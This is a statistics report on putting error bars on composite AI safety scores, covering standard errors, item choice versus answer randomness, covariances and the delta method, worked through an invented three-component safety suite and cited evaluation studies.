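# Error bars for composite AI safety scores: the delta method, its limits and how many test items a claim needs

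## What a composite safety score is and why it needs an error bar

A composite safety score is a single number that summarises how safely an AI model behaves across several tests. For example, one test counts how often the model refuses to help with a crime, and another counts how often it refuses to answer a harmless question. A fixed formula combines the results. Developers and buyers want a single number because they have to make a yes-or-no decision about releasing or buying the model, which they do by comparing the score with a minimum.

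The score depends partly on luck, because testers can only try a limited set of requests, and a different set of the same kind and size would have produced a slightly different score. An error bar is a range around the score that shows how large such differences are likely to be. Without one, nobody can tell whether a model that scored 0.88 against a minimum of 0.85 is really above the minimum or was just given an easy set of requests.

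### From test items to a verdict

The smallest unit of an evaluation is an item, which is one question, prompt or task that receives a score. Many safety items are pass or fail, so the score is 1 or 0. A component score is the average score over one set of items. For example, a model that refuses 45 of 50 harmful requests scores 0.90 on the refusal component. A composite score combines several component scores using a formula that the designers fix in advance.

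A model that refuses every request scores 1 on harmful requests and 0 on harmless ones. The ordinary average of these scores is 0.5, but the geometric mean, which multiplies the n component scores together and takes the nth root, is 0. Designers who don't want a high score on one test to make up for failure on another therefore have a reason to prefer the geometric mean.

The last step is to compare the score with a threshold. *AILuminate* (2025) describes a safety benchmark from the organisation MLCommons, in which an automatic grader marks each response as violating the safety standard or not. MLCommons divides the tested system's share of violating responses by a reference system's share, and fixed cut-offs turn that ratio into a grade. A ratio of 0.5 or less earns "Very Good", a ratio above 0.5 and up to 1.5 earns "Good", and a ratio of 3 or more earns "Poor". The single top-level grade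 is meant to help non-technical users with questions such as whether to release a system. Both shares are measured, so the ratio is itself a small composite, and a system at 1.45 gets a better grade than one at 1.55 even if the difference is noise. MLCommons acknowledges that a result's error band can span several grades. The band it drew covers only the grader's mistakes, and MLCommons names the choice of prompts as a further source of error.

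Sokolov, Giudici and Kolesnikov (2026), in *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores*, treat every claim of compliance as a statistical decision, because it compares an estimate with a threshold. They study a score that combines a model's accuracy, explainability and robustness. Earlier work had reported this score without an error bar.

Benchmark results are usually reported without error bars. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from conference papers of 2018 to 2024. Of these benchmarks, 61.2% measured a quality made up of several parts, yet only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review covered research benchmarks, not release decisions, and practice may have improved since 2024. But the problem remained in February 2026, when the US National Institute of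 Standards and Technology (NIST) published a statistical guide for evaluators. Its announcement, *New Report*, lists the failure to quantify uncertainty accurately among the gaps that can make it difficult or impossible to base decisions on benchmark results.

### Standard error, confidence interval and coverage

Suppose testers send a model 100 harmful requests and it refuses 90. They do not care about those 100 requests as such. They care about harmful requests of that kind in general, so they treat the 100 as random draws from a much larger population, which is the assumption that Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, places under the whole analysis. The true refusal rate is the rate across that population, and 0.90 is an estimate of it. (The assumption is often generous. In the review by Bean and colleagues, only 17.1% of benchmarks used random sampling of items even in part.)

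With 100 fresh requests the model might refuse 87, or 94. The standard error is the standard deviation that the estimate would show over many such repetitions. Shalizi (2021), in *Propagation of Error, and Standard Errors for Derived Quantities*, warns against confusing it with the standard deviation of the data, and the two do differ a great deal here. The individual scores, all of them 0 or 1, have a standard deviation of 0.3. Their mean is far steadier, with a standard error of

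√(0.90 × 0.10 / 100) = 0.03.

Nobody has to repeat the evaluation to get this figure, because one run supplies everything the formula needs.

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, here from 0.841 to 0.959. Quadrupling the number of items halves the interval's width. If the testers had used 400 requests and found the same 90%, the standard error would have been 0.015 and the interval 0.871 to 0.929.

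The "95%" describes the procedure, not any single interval. If a thousand teams each drew a fresh set of items and calculated an interval, about 950 of those intervals should contain the true rate. Coverage is the share that actually do, and the arithmetic doesn't guarantee that it will be 95%.

A nominal 95% interval sometimes covers the true pass rate much less than 95% of the time. Suppose a model passes all 20 items of a small test. The formula gives a standard error of zero, so the interval shrinks to the single point 1.00. But a model with a true pass rate of 0.95 will pass all 20 items in about 36% of evaluations, and the interval will miss the true rate each time. Across all possible outcomes, the interval covers this model's true rate only about 64% of the time.

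So an error bar raises two questions, and it is easy to answer one and think one has answered both:

- Is the interval narrow enough to decide? An interval from 0.80 to 0.95 is no help to someone who must know whether a score exceeds 0.85.
- Does the interval contain the truth as often as its label says? If a "95%" interval has 80% coverage, a comfortable margin above the threshold may be an illusion.

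Adding test items narrows almost any interval but doesn't necessarily make it trustworthy. For example, if a test consists of 30 questions, each worded ten ways, treating the 300 items as unrelated gives an interval that is too narrow, and adding more rewordings narrows it further.

Sokolov and colleagues measured how far a composite score's intervals can drift from their nominal coverage, the share of intervals that should contain the true score. They ran simulations in which they knew the true score, with nine scenarios, test samples of 100 to 800 cases and 1,000 repetitions per scenario. Their intervals came from the bootstrap, a method that redraws the test data many times and recalculates the score each time. All three components of their score use the same test cases, so a lucky draw can shift several components at once. When the bootstrap preserved that link, the nominal 95% intervals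 covered the true score in 94.1% to 97.1% of repetitions. When it treated the components as independent, coverage ranged from 80.2%, where about one interval in five missed the true score, to 99.8%, where the intervals were wider than necessary. A reader who saw only one of these intervals could not tell from its width whether it was too narrow or too wide.

### A composite without an interval

*Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (Pal, 2026) reports a composite score that needs an error bar but has none. The study tested twelve language models for resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts built to make a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. Each model first received 400 plain harmful requests, then the same requests inside published jailbreak templates. A classifier judged which replies did what the request asked, and the attack success rate is the share that did.

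For readers who want one number, Pal combined four sub-scores:

- the attack success rate on the wrapped requests;
- the share of replies that were neither a clear refusal nor a clear compliance;
- the uplift, meaning the rise in attack success from plain to wrapped requests;
- the gap in attack success between cybercrime requests and requests close to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

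Pal rescaled each sub-score so that the best of the twelve models got 100 and the worst got 0, then took the geometric mean to penalize models that do badly on any one sub-score. The composite scores were 100 for Gemini-2.5-Pro, about 91 for DeepSeek-V3, about 78 for Phi-3.5-mini and 0 for Qwen2.5-0.5B.

Pal labels this score "descriptive only" and gives good reasons for caution. Uplift and wrapped attack success correlate at 0.996 across the models, so the composite in effect counts the same thing twice. The rescaling also makes each model's score depend on the best and worst performers in the pool. The score would change if either dropped out, and sampling error in their results affects every other model's score.

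The study gives 95% intervals for the attack success rates on wrapped requests, and they overlap a good deal: 6.9% to 12.7% for Gemini-2.5-Pro and 9.2% to 15.6% for DeepSeek-V3. It gives no interval for the composite, so the nine-point difference between the two models looks more certain than it is. Most of that difference comes from the fourth sub-score. DeepSeek-V3 complied with 14.8% of the cybercrime requests and 6.3% of the weapons-related ones, a gap of 8.5 points, but each category held only about 80 requests. A rough calculation from those counts puts the standard error of the gap near 4.8 points, which gives a 95% interval from about −1 to 18. If DeepSeek-V3 had had the same 1.1-point gap as Gemini-2.5-Pro, with all else equal, its composite would have been about 97.

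Building a proper interval for this score would take more than adding up four separate errors. The wrapped attack rate enters two of the sub-scores directly, once on its own and once inside the uplift, so a chance run of successful attacks damages both together. (The 0.996 is a different matter: it describes how the sub-scores vary from model to model, and not how their sampling errors move within one model.)

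### The running example

The rest of this report uses a simpler, invented suite as its running example to make the steps easier to follow. The suite tests a model on harmful requests, which the model should refuse; harmless requests, which it should answer; and agent tasks, which it should complete using software tools without doing anything unsafe.

| Component | Items | Passed | Component score | Extra failures that would bring the composite below 0.85 |
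|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 200 | 190 | 0.95 | 20 |
| Harmless requests answered | 150 | 135 | 0.90 | 14 |
| Agent tasks completed safely | 60 | 48 | 0.80 | 5 |

The composite is the geometric mean of the three component scores:

(0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80)^(1/3) = 0.684^(1/3) ≈ 0.881.

The designers require at least 0.85, so the model passes with 0.031 to spare.

The last column of the table shows how many more failures in one component would erase that margin if the other two stayed fixed. It would take 20 more among the harmful requests, but only five more among the agent tasks. The agent tasks are the smallest set and have the lowest score, and a drop in a low component lowers a geometric mean more than an equal drop in a high one. We can't tell from the 0.881 alone whether five extra failures in 60 would be ordinary bad luck or a rare accident.

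No item belongs to more than one set, so a lucky draw of harmful requests doesn't affect the draw of agent tasks. In the score that Sokolov and colleagues studied, by contrast, all the components share their test cases. The example also starts by assuming that the grader makes no mistakes and that the items are unrelated, conditions that real suites rarely meet.

### The delta method

The formula that gave 0.03 for the 100 requests works for the mean of one set of items. The composite of 0.881 is the cube root of a product of three such means, and no equally simple formula gives its standard error. The delta method approximates the scoring formula near the observed scores by its tangent, a straight-line combination of the components. Elementary rules then give the error of that combination from the components' errors. Shalizi presents the same calculation under its older name, propagation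 of error. Pal used it to put standard errors on the change in log-odds between plain and wrapped requests, but not on the composite.

The origin of the delta method is unclear. Ver Hoef's *Who Invented the Delta Method?* (2012) traced it to a rarely credited 1938 note by Robert Dorfman in the *Biometric Bulletin*, an obscure journal published by the Worcester State Hospital in Massachusetts. The statistician Stephen Portnoy replied with an earlier case, recounted in a colleague's blog post, *Dawn of the δ-method* (2016). In 1935 the mathematician Joseph Doob had already called the method "well-known" and cited earlier work by Sewall Wright and Truman Kelley, whose use of it dates from 1928. *A History of the Delta Method and Some New Results* (2023) concludes that nobody seems to know for certain when the first paper appeared.

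Doob's paper was probably the first to justify the method formally. It dealt with limiting distributions, which describe how a statistic behaves as the number of observations grows without bound, so it doesn't guarantee that the method is accurate for a set of 60 agent tasks.

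## Estimating the error of each component score

The model in the running example refused 190 of 200 harmful requests, a score of 0.95. The standard error of that score depends on whether the testers want to make a claim about those 200 requests or about harmful requests of that kind in general, so they have to choose before calculating it. In both cases, the score can change because the model might answer the same request differently next time. For the general claim, it can also change because another 200 requests might be easier or harder to refuse.

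### These items, or all items of the kind

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a guide published by NIST as AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark. Generalized accuracy is its performance on all the similar questions that the benchmark might have contained. The interval for generalized accuracy is wider because it also accounts for chance in which questions the designers picked.

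The guide applies both measures to 22 frontier language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. NIST notes that on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. One model can therefore reliably beat another on these questions even when there is no good evidence that it would do so on new ones.

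The ordinary calculation, which divides the standard deviation of the question scores by √n, gave valid intervals for generalized accuracy. Its intervals for benchmark accuracy were much too wide because it counted differences in question difficulty as error, even though the questions were fixed. Keller and colleagues got narrower intervals for generalized accuracy from a generalized linear mixed model, a type of regression that treats question difficulties as random draws from a common distribution. Its accuracy estimates were similar to the plain averages. However, the model requires more assumptions, and the gain in precision is real only if the model fits the data.

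Most safety claims concern generalized accuracy, since the public will send requests other than the 200 in the test. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, accepts the narrower reading only when the specific questions are the goal, as in a driving test whose questions are public. A safety equivalent might be a contract with a fixed list of requests that the model must refuse.

### When the items are not a random sample

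Siska, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, object that benchmark prompts are generally not a random sample from any real-world distribution of interest. The relevant distribution depends on the use, since a bank's chatbot and a chemistry tutor receive different harmful requests. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, tested models on the 100 most recent free problems from LeetCode, a site of programming exercises, and acknowledge that treating those problems as random draws is an idealisation.

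A small calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose that 100 of the harmful requests in the running example concern fraud, and the model refuses 98 of them, while the other 100 concern drugs, and it refuses 92. The score is 0.95. If nine in ten harmful requests after release concern drugs, the true refusal rate is

0.1 × 0.98 + 0.9 × 0.92 = 0.926.

The gap of 0.024 is larger than the score's standard error of 0.015. Using ten times as many test requests in the same mix would shrink the standard error but would not change the gap. If testers know the mix of requests in real use, they can weight the categories to match it. Otherwise, they can at least state which population their items resemble.

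The objection is right that the interval leaves out some error, but that is no reason to use the narrower interval for fixed items, which leaves out even more. An interval for generalized accuracy is best read as a minimum estimate of the uncertainty, because it covers random variation in which items were drawn from whatever population they represent, but not the mismatch between that population and real use.

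### The standard error of a mean

Let s₁ to sₙ be the scores on n independent items and s̄ their mean. The variance of a sum of independent quantities is the sum of their variances, so the sum of the scores has variance n × Var(s). Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², which leaves

Var(s̄) = Var(s) / n.

The standard error is the square root of this. Testers don't know Var(s), but they can estimate it from the scores themselves:

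SE = √( [Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² / (n − 1)] / n ).

The n − 1 corrects for the fact that scores lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one.

Pass/fail scores have a shorter form. A score of 0 or 1 equals its own square, so if the true pass rate is p, the average of s² is also p. The variance is the average of s² minus the square of the average, which is p − p², or p(1 − p). Putting the observed score in place of p gives the formula from the previous section:

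SE = √( s̄(1 − s̄) / n ).

The pass/fail formula is wrong for items that allow partial credit. If a model got half marks on every item, its scores would not vary, yet the formula would give them the same variance as coin tosses. Miller found this mistake in the technical report on Meta's Llama 3 models, where it tended to make the intervals too wide.

For the running example, the pass/fail formula gives:

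| Component | Calculation | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | √(0.95 × 0.05 / 200) | 0.015 | 0.920 to 0.980 |
| Harmless requests answered | √(0.90 × 0.10 / 150) | 0.024 | 0.852 to 0.948 |
| Agent tasks completed safely | √(0.80 × 0.20 / 60) | 0.052 | 0.699 to 0.901 |

The standard error for the agent tasks is more than three times that for the harmful requests. Having 60 items instead of 200 accounts for a factor of 1.8. The agent tasks' lower score accounts for another factor of 1.8, because pass/fail scores vary most when the pass rate is near one half.

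Five extra failures among the agent tasks, enough to make the composite fail, could easily be bad luck. They would lower the component score by 0.083, or 1.6 standard errors, and a model with a true pass rate of 0.80 does at least that badly in about 8% of evaluations. Among the harmful requests, it would take 20 extra failures to make the composite fail. That is a drop of 6.5 standard errors, which would almost never happen by chance.

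All three figures still assume that the grader makes no errors and that the items are unrelated. Items that share a template or passage need clustered standard errors. The intervals also assume a roughly normal distribution, which may not hold when the test set is small or the score is extreme.

### Item choice and answer randomness

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same model can refuse a request today and comply tomorrow. Give each item its own pass rate x, the share of attempts that the model would pass if it tried that item again and again. The variance of a single pass/fail score then splits in two:

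Var(s) = Var(x) + mean of x(1 − x).

The error from item choice comes from differences in pass rate between items, which Var(x) measures. The error from answer randomness comes from the model's unpredictability on a given item, which the mean of x(1 − x) measures. Wang calls these errors data noise and prediction noise.

Tests with the same average score can differ in how much of their variance comes from repeated attempts at the same item and how much comes from differences between items. NIST gives the example of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83%. One consists of word problems about small tables of data, and the other involves judging whether an argument is logically valid. The models' results varied less between attempts at the same problem on the table task than on the logic task, but more from one problem to another.

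If the model answers each item K times and the testers average its scores, only the answer randomness shrinks:

Var(s̄) = [ Var(x) + (mean of x(1 − x)) / K ] / n.

With one answer per item, the two parts add up to p(1 − p), so the ordinary formula gives a valid error bar from a single run even if the parts aren't separated. Separating them matters when deciding whether repeated answers are worth collecting.

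Miller works through a case in which items range evenly from impossible to certain, so that x is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The variance from item choice is then 1/12. The variance from answer randomness is the mean of x(1 − x), which is the mean of x minus the mean of x², or 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. The total is 1/4, so item choice contributes a third and answer randomness two thirds. With K answers per item, the total variance is (1 + 2/K)/3 times its value with one answer.

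| Answers per item | Variance left | Cut in variance | Variance left if the same number of answers went to fresh items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | none | 1 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 6 | 4/9 | 5/9 | 1/6 |
| No limit | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |

Collecting more answers to the same items can reduce the variance by at most two thirds, because repetition doesn't change which items are in the test. The last column shows that adding new items always improves precision more than collecting the same number of repeated answers, although new items may cost more to produce.

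Repetition usually helps less on actual benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues ran 16 models five times on each of 99 problems under each of two prompts. On average, a model passed all five attempts or failed all five on 79.7% of the problems. For the median model, unlimited repetition would cut the variance by about a quarter and the width of the interval by 14%. They used a temperature of 0.3, which makes the choice of words less random than usual, and repetition would probably help more at higher temperatures. For SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks, Wang's project website, *Measuring all the noises of LLM evals* (2026), lists a total standard error of 2.2 percentage points and 1.8 points from item choice alone. Variance is the square of the standard error, so repetition could cut it by at most about a third.

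Setting the temperature to zero removes the randomness by making the model always pick its most likely next word, but Miller advises against it unless the model will run that way in use. In his example of true/false questions with pass rates spread uniformly between 0 and 1, an item with a pass rate of 0.6 becomes a certain pass and one with 0.4 a certain failure. The variance from item choice triples from 1/12 to 1/4, so a single run is no more precise than before and repeating it no longer helps. The change can also shift the average score.

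### Estimating the split from repeated answers

Suppose the testers run each of the 60 agent tasks twice. The model passes both attempts on 42 tasks, one on 12, and neither on 6, which again gives a score of 0.80.

For an item with observed pass rate x̂ over K attempts, the estimated variance from answer randomness is x̂(1 − x̂) × K/(K − 1). Each of the 12 split tasks contributes 0.5 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.5 and the others contribute 0, so the average over all 60 tasks is 12 × 0.5 / 60 = 0.10.

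The observed task averages (1, 0.5 or 0) have a variance of 0.11, but part of this is answer randomness, since two attempts are too few to measure a task's pass rate precisely. Averaging over two attempts halves the answer variance of 0.10, and subtracting the resulting 0.05 leaves 0.06 for item choice. As a check, 0.06 + 0.10 = 0.16, which matches the variance of a single attempt, 0.80 × 0.20.

The subtraction is easy to forget, and adding items doesn't correct the resulting error. Wang tested it by comparing pairs of models on 500 mathematics problems, using five answers per problem and treating estimates from 1,000 answers as the truth. Without the subtraction, the estimated item-choice variance was typically off by 70%, even when he resampled the problems to make a set of 2,000.

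The two components give a standard error for each claim:

| Claim or method | Calculation | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks of the kind, one attempt each | √(0.16 / 60) | 0.052 |
| All tasks of the kind, two attempts each | √(0.11 / 60) | 0.043 |
| These 60 tasks only, two attempts each | √(0.10 / 120) | 0.029 |
| Mistaken pooling of 120 results | √(0.16 / 120) | 0.037 |

The last row treats two attempts at each of 60 tasks as 120 separate tasks. The resulting error estimate is too small for a claim about all tasks of this kind and too large for a claim about these 60. Zhou and colleagues measured the effect of the same mistake with five runs per problem. Pooling the runs gave an interval about half as wide as it should have been for new problems and about twice as wide as for the fixed set.

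### Do repeated runs vary more than coin flips?

The split treats repeated attempts at one item as independent flips of a coin with a fixed bias. Buran and Čadek (2026), in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, report more variation than that in repeated evaluations, especially of agents. They began with a Rasch model, which gives each AI system an ability and each task a difficulty and predicts the pass rate from the difference. They then replaced the binomial distribution, which describes independent coin flips, with a beta-binomial, in which the coin's bias itself varies around the predicted pass rate p. A single number, κ, controls how much it varies. Over m attempts, the variance of the number of passes becomes

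m × p(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)/(κ + 1)].

A very large κ brings back ordinary coin flips. With κ = 4 and four attempts, the variance is 1.6 times as large.

The beta-binomial fitted much better on both of their benchmarks: AIME 2025, a school mathematics competition, and Toolathlon, a set of agent tasks. The ranking of the systems hardly changed, but standard approaches substantially underestimated the uncertainty. AIME is weak evidence about today's best models, since each year's test has only about 30 problems and, according to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), frontier models now saturate such competitions. But the beta-binomial also predicted results far better than the binomial in *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026), where ten models looked for 95 known software vulnerabilities in four passes each, with and without extra context.

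Part of this excess may come from the Rasch model, which allows each task only one difficulty. If a system has an unusual weakness on some task, the predicted pass rate will be wrong, and repeated attempts will agree more often than the model predicts. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) shows how strongly repetition magnifies such errors. A pass rate that is wrong by 0.3 has little effect with one attempt per item but produces a very large apparent excess with many. The formula √(s̄(1 − s̄)/n) avoids this problem because it doesn't predict pass rates for individual items, and Var(x) includes the differences between them whatever their cause. The beta-binomial results are therefore evidence mainly against intervals that rely on a predicted difficulty for each item. Mixed models of the kind NIST recommends need the same check.

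A disturbance that affects a whole run would be a more serious problem for the simple formula. If a provider changes its software or a test server slows down, many items can fail together, and adding items won't average out the resulting error.

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each of twelve agent setups ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The gap between a setup's best and worst run ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The gap between the best and worst of ten runs is normally about three standard deviations, so these gaps suggest a standard deviation of roughly 0.7 to 2 points between runs.

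Their figures for tasks solved in all five attempts, and in at least one of five, allow a rough estimate of how much the scores should vary if all answers are independent. For the model Devstral-2 in the simpler of their two agent programs, the predicted standard deviation is about 1.1 points, and they observed 1.1. For DeepSWE-preview in the other program, the prediction is 1.3 to 1.4 points, and they observed 1.5. Ten runs can't rule out a small disturbance shared across answers, but independent variation in the answers explains nearly all the variation in these two cases.

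Models' answers to refusal tests also vary a lot when the same prompt is repeated. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open models, once for each combination of four temperatures and five random seeds (the numbers that start the random choice of words). A judge model labelled each reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received more than one label over the 20 replies. Even at temperature zero, 5% to 12% did, although some of those changes occurred because the judge sometimes gave different labels to identical replies.

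For one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, a single reply matched the majority label of all 20 replies for 92.5% of prompts. Larsen concludes that testing each prompt once is unreliable. He is right about verdicts on particular prompts, but his conclusion doesn't carry over to the overall refusal rate, because mistakes in both directions partly cancel and the single-run standard error already includes answer randomness. His results show that refusals are not fixed properties of the prompts, but they don't show that refusals vary more than independent coin flips would.

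Testers who suspect a shared disturbance can repeat the whole suite on different days and compare the spread of the run scores with the spread predicted by the item-level split. A handful of runs will reveal only a large disturbance. In a simulation by Wang with 100 questions and five runs, the variance estimate based on run scores was about 500 times as variable as the one based on individual questions.

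### When components share items

The standard error of a composite depends on the standard error of each component and on whether the components' errors move together, which is measured by the covariance of each pair of component scores. The covariance is positive if a draw of items that raises one score also tends to raise the other, and negative if it tends to lower the other. A covariance matrix is a table with the variance of each component score on the diagonal and the covariance of each pair elsewhere.

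To estimate it, testers should keep one row per item and one column per component. If components A and B score the same n items, the covariance of their means is

Cov(Ā, B̄) = Σ(aᵢ − Ā)(bᵢ − B̄) / [n(n − 1)].

Suppose each of 100 agent tasks is scored for completion and for safety. The model completes 65 tasks safely, completes 15 by breaking a rule, and fails to complete the other 20 but stays safe. Its scores are 0.80 for completion and 0.85 for safety. If the two were unrelated, it would complete 68% of tasks safely (0.80 × 0.85) rather than 65%. The covariance between the two task-level scores is therefore about −0.03, and dividing by the 100 tasks gives a covariance of about −0.0003 between the component scores. A sample with more tasks that the model completes by breaking a rule would raise completion and lower safety.

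Someone who kept only the two averages could not recover this number. The rows also have to match the way the testers collected the scores:

- If the model answers each item several times, average the answers within each row first.
- If both scores come from the same answer, take them from that same answer, so that the row also captures the luck they share.
- If A has n_A items and B has n_B, and only m items belong to both, calculate the covariance between rows on the shared items and multiply it by m/(n_A × n_B).

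The same method works for the scores of two models on the same items, as in MLCommons' ratio of a tested system's score to a reference system's score. Miller shows that the covariance between the two scores comes entirely from the items, because the random parts of the two models' answers are independent.

The bootstrap gives the same information without a formula for each pair, as long as each redraw takes n whole rows at random with replacement. After a few thousand redraws, the variances and covariances of the recalculated component scores estimate the covariance matrix. Miller considers this unnecessary for a simple mean, and Wang shows that it agrees with the direct formula. It is more useful when a suite has many overlapping components. Redrawing each column separately would lose the covariances, which is the mistake that made coverage inaccurate in the simulations by Sokolov and colleagues.

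In the running example the three item sets don't overlap, so every covariance is zero:

| | Harmful requests | Harmless requests | Agent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 0.00024 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless requests | 0 | 0.00060 | 0 |
| Agent tasks | 0 | 0 | 0.00267 |

Setting the covariances between the component scores' errors to zero depends on the runs as well as the items. If a software change by the provider made the model worse at all three tests on the same day, the errors would be correlated even though the tests share no items.

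## Carrying component errors into the composite score

The three components of the running example have standard errors of 0.015 (harmful requests), 0.024 (harmless requests) and 0.052 (agent tasks). How much each error contributes to the uncertainty in the composite score of 0.881 depends on how much the composite changes when that component changes. For instance, if five more agent tasks failed, the agent score would fall by 0.083, but the composite would fall by 0.032. The delta method measures this sensitivity for every component and combines it with the standard errors and covariances to get a standard error for the composite.

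### Deriving the formula

Let c₁ to cₘ be the observed component scores, t₁ to tₘ the true ones, and g the scoring formula. The slope dₖ, which is the partial derivative of g with respect to component k, is the change in the composite per unit change in that component while the others stay fixed. The gradient d is the list of these slopes.

Over a short enough stretch, a smooth curve is almost a straight line. So if the observed scores are close to the true ones,

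g(c) ≈ g(t) + d₁(c₁ − t₁) + … + dₘ(cₘ − tₘ).

This is the first-order Taylor expansion of g, and its graph is the tangent. In the running example, the slope for the agent tasks is 0.367, so along the tangent five extra failures would lower the composite by 0.367 × 0.083 = 0.031, to 0.8505. The scoring formula gives 0.8494.

The true scores are constants and add nothing to the variance, which leaves a weighted sum of the observed scores with the slopes as weights. For two components, the variance of such a sum is

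Var(d₁c₁ + d₂c₂) = d₁² Var(c₁) + d₂² Var(c₂) + 2d₁d₂ Cov(c₁, c₂).

More components add a squared term each and a covariance term for every pair. With V as the covariance matrix, the whole sum fits in one line:

Var(g(c)) ≈ dᵀ V d,

where dᵀ is the gradient written as a row. The square root is the standard error of the composite. Testers don't know the true scores, so they calculate the slopes at the observed scores and use the estimated covariance matrix.

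### Conditions, and what "asymptotic" promises

Zepeda-Tello, Schomaker and colleagues (2022), in *The Delta-Method and Influence Function in Medical Statistics*, set out the general theorem for researchers who need error bars on quantities such as the ratio of two risks. For a composite score, an interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side is justified if:

- The component scores are jointly close to normal, meaning that every weighted sum of them is close to normal. It isn't enough for each score to look normal on its own. For averages over many independent items, the central limit theorem supplies this condition.
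- The formula is differentiable at the true scores, so that it has a single tangent there. The minimum of several scores fails this test where two of them tie for lowest.
- The gradient is not zero. Suppose a composite uses the squared gap between a model's refusal rates in two languages. If the true rates are equal, the tangent is flat and predicts no sampling error at all, although the measured gap would change with every new set of items.

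The theorem is asymptotic, so it holds only in the limit of ever more items in every component. *Applying the Delta Method in Metric Analytics* (Deng, Knoblich and Lu, 2018), a guide based on Microsoft's online experiments, explains that the method works because the tangent omits an amount proportional to the square of the sampling error. Quadrupling the items halves the sampling error but cuts the omitted amount to about a quarter, so with enough items it becomes trivial compared with the error bar.

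The theorem gives no minimum number of items, and the number needed varies a great deal with the formula and the data. When Deng and colleagues simulated the ratio of two averages with only 20 observations in each group, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 93.2% to 94.2% of the time. Takahashi, Yamamoto and colleagues simulated a score that averages a classifier's performance over three classes, two of them rare (*Confidence interval for micro-averaged F1 and macro-averaged F1 scores*, 2021). Their delta-method intervals contained the true value 79.0% of the time with 25 cases in total, 91.4% with 100 and 94.4% with 500.

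With 25 cases, each rare class had only two or three members on average, yet each counted for a third of the score. The size of the smallest influential group is therefore a better guide than the total number of items. In the running example, that group is the 60 agent tasks in the 410-item suite.

### The first error bar for the running example

The slopes of a geometric mean are easiest to find through logarithms. The logarithm of the composite is the average of the logarithms of the three components, and differentiating both sides gives dₖ/g = 1/(3cₖ), so

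dₖ = g/(3cₖ).

| Component | Slope | Standard error | Slope × standard error | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 0.309 | 0.0154 | 0.0048 | 5% |
| Harmless requests answered | 0.326 | 0.0245 | 0.0080 | 14% |
| Agent tasks completed safely | 0.367 | 0.0516 | 0.0190 | 81% |

The item sets don't overlap, so the covariances are zero and only the squared terms remain:

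SE = √(0.0048² + 0.0080² + 0.0190²) = 0.021.

The 95% interval runs from 0.840 to 0.922. It includes the required minimum of 0.85, which the score of 0.881 appeared to clear.

The agent tasks contribute about 81% of the composite's variance, mainly because their standard error is large, as their slope is only 19% steeper than that of the harmful requests. Even if the testers knew the other two scores exactly, the composite's standard error would fall only from 0.021 to 0.019.

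Other kinds of average give similar results for these three scores:

| Composite | Score | Standard error | 95% interval | Agent tasks' share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.883 | 0.020 | 0.845 to 0.922 | 76% |
| Geometric mean | 0.881 | 0.021 | 0.840 to 0.922 | 81% |
| Harmonic mean | 0.879 | 0.023 | 0.834 to 0.923 | 84% |

The arithmetic mean has a constant slope of one third with respect to each score, so its standard error of 0.020 involves no approximation. The geometric mean gives more weight to low scores, and here the lowest score is also the least certain. But the choice of average has little effect because the three scores are fairly close.

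### Slopes for the usual formulas

Only the slopes differ between scoring formulas. In the table, g is the composite's value and m is the number of components.

| Composite | Formula | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted mean | w₁c₁ + … + wₘcₘ | wₖ |
| Geometric mean | (c₁ × … × cₘ)^(1/m) | g/(m cₖ) |
| Harmonic mean | m/(1/c₁ + … + 1/cₘ) | g²/(m cₖ²) |
| F1, from precision P and recall R | 2PR/(P + R) | g²/(2P²) for P, g²/(2R²) for R |
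| Product of stages | c₁ × … × cₘ | g/cₖ |
| Ratio to a reference model | a/b | 1/b for a, −a/b² for b |
| k successes in a row | p^k | k p^(k−1) |

#### Averages

A weighted mean is linear, so the delta method's variance formula is exact for it. *Beyond statistical significance* (2025) argues that the arithmetic mean is popular because it is simple and its error has a closed form, and warns that the geometric mean and the median may be less well behaved.

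The difference between the averages grows when one component is weak. Take three components with scores of 0.90, 0.90 and 0.30:

| Composite | Score | Slope for each strong component | Slope for the weak component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Geometric mean | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.54 | 0.12 | 1.08 |

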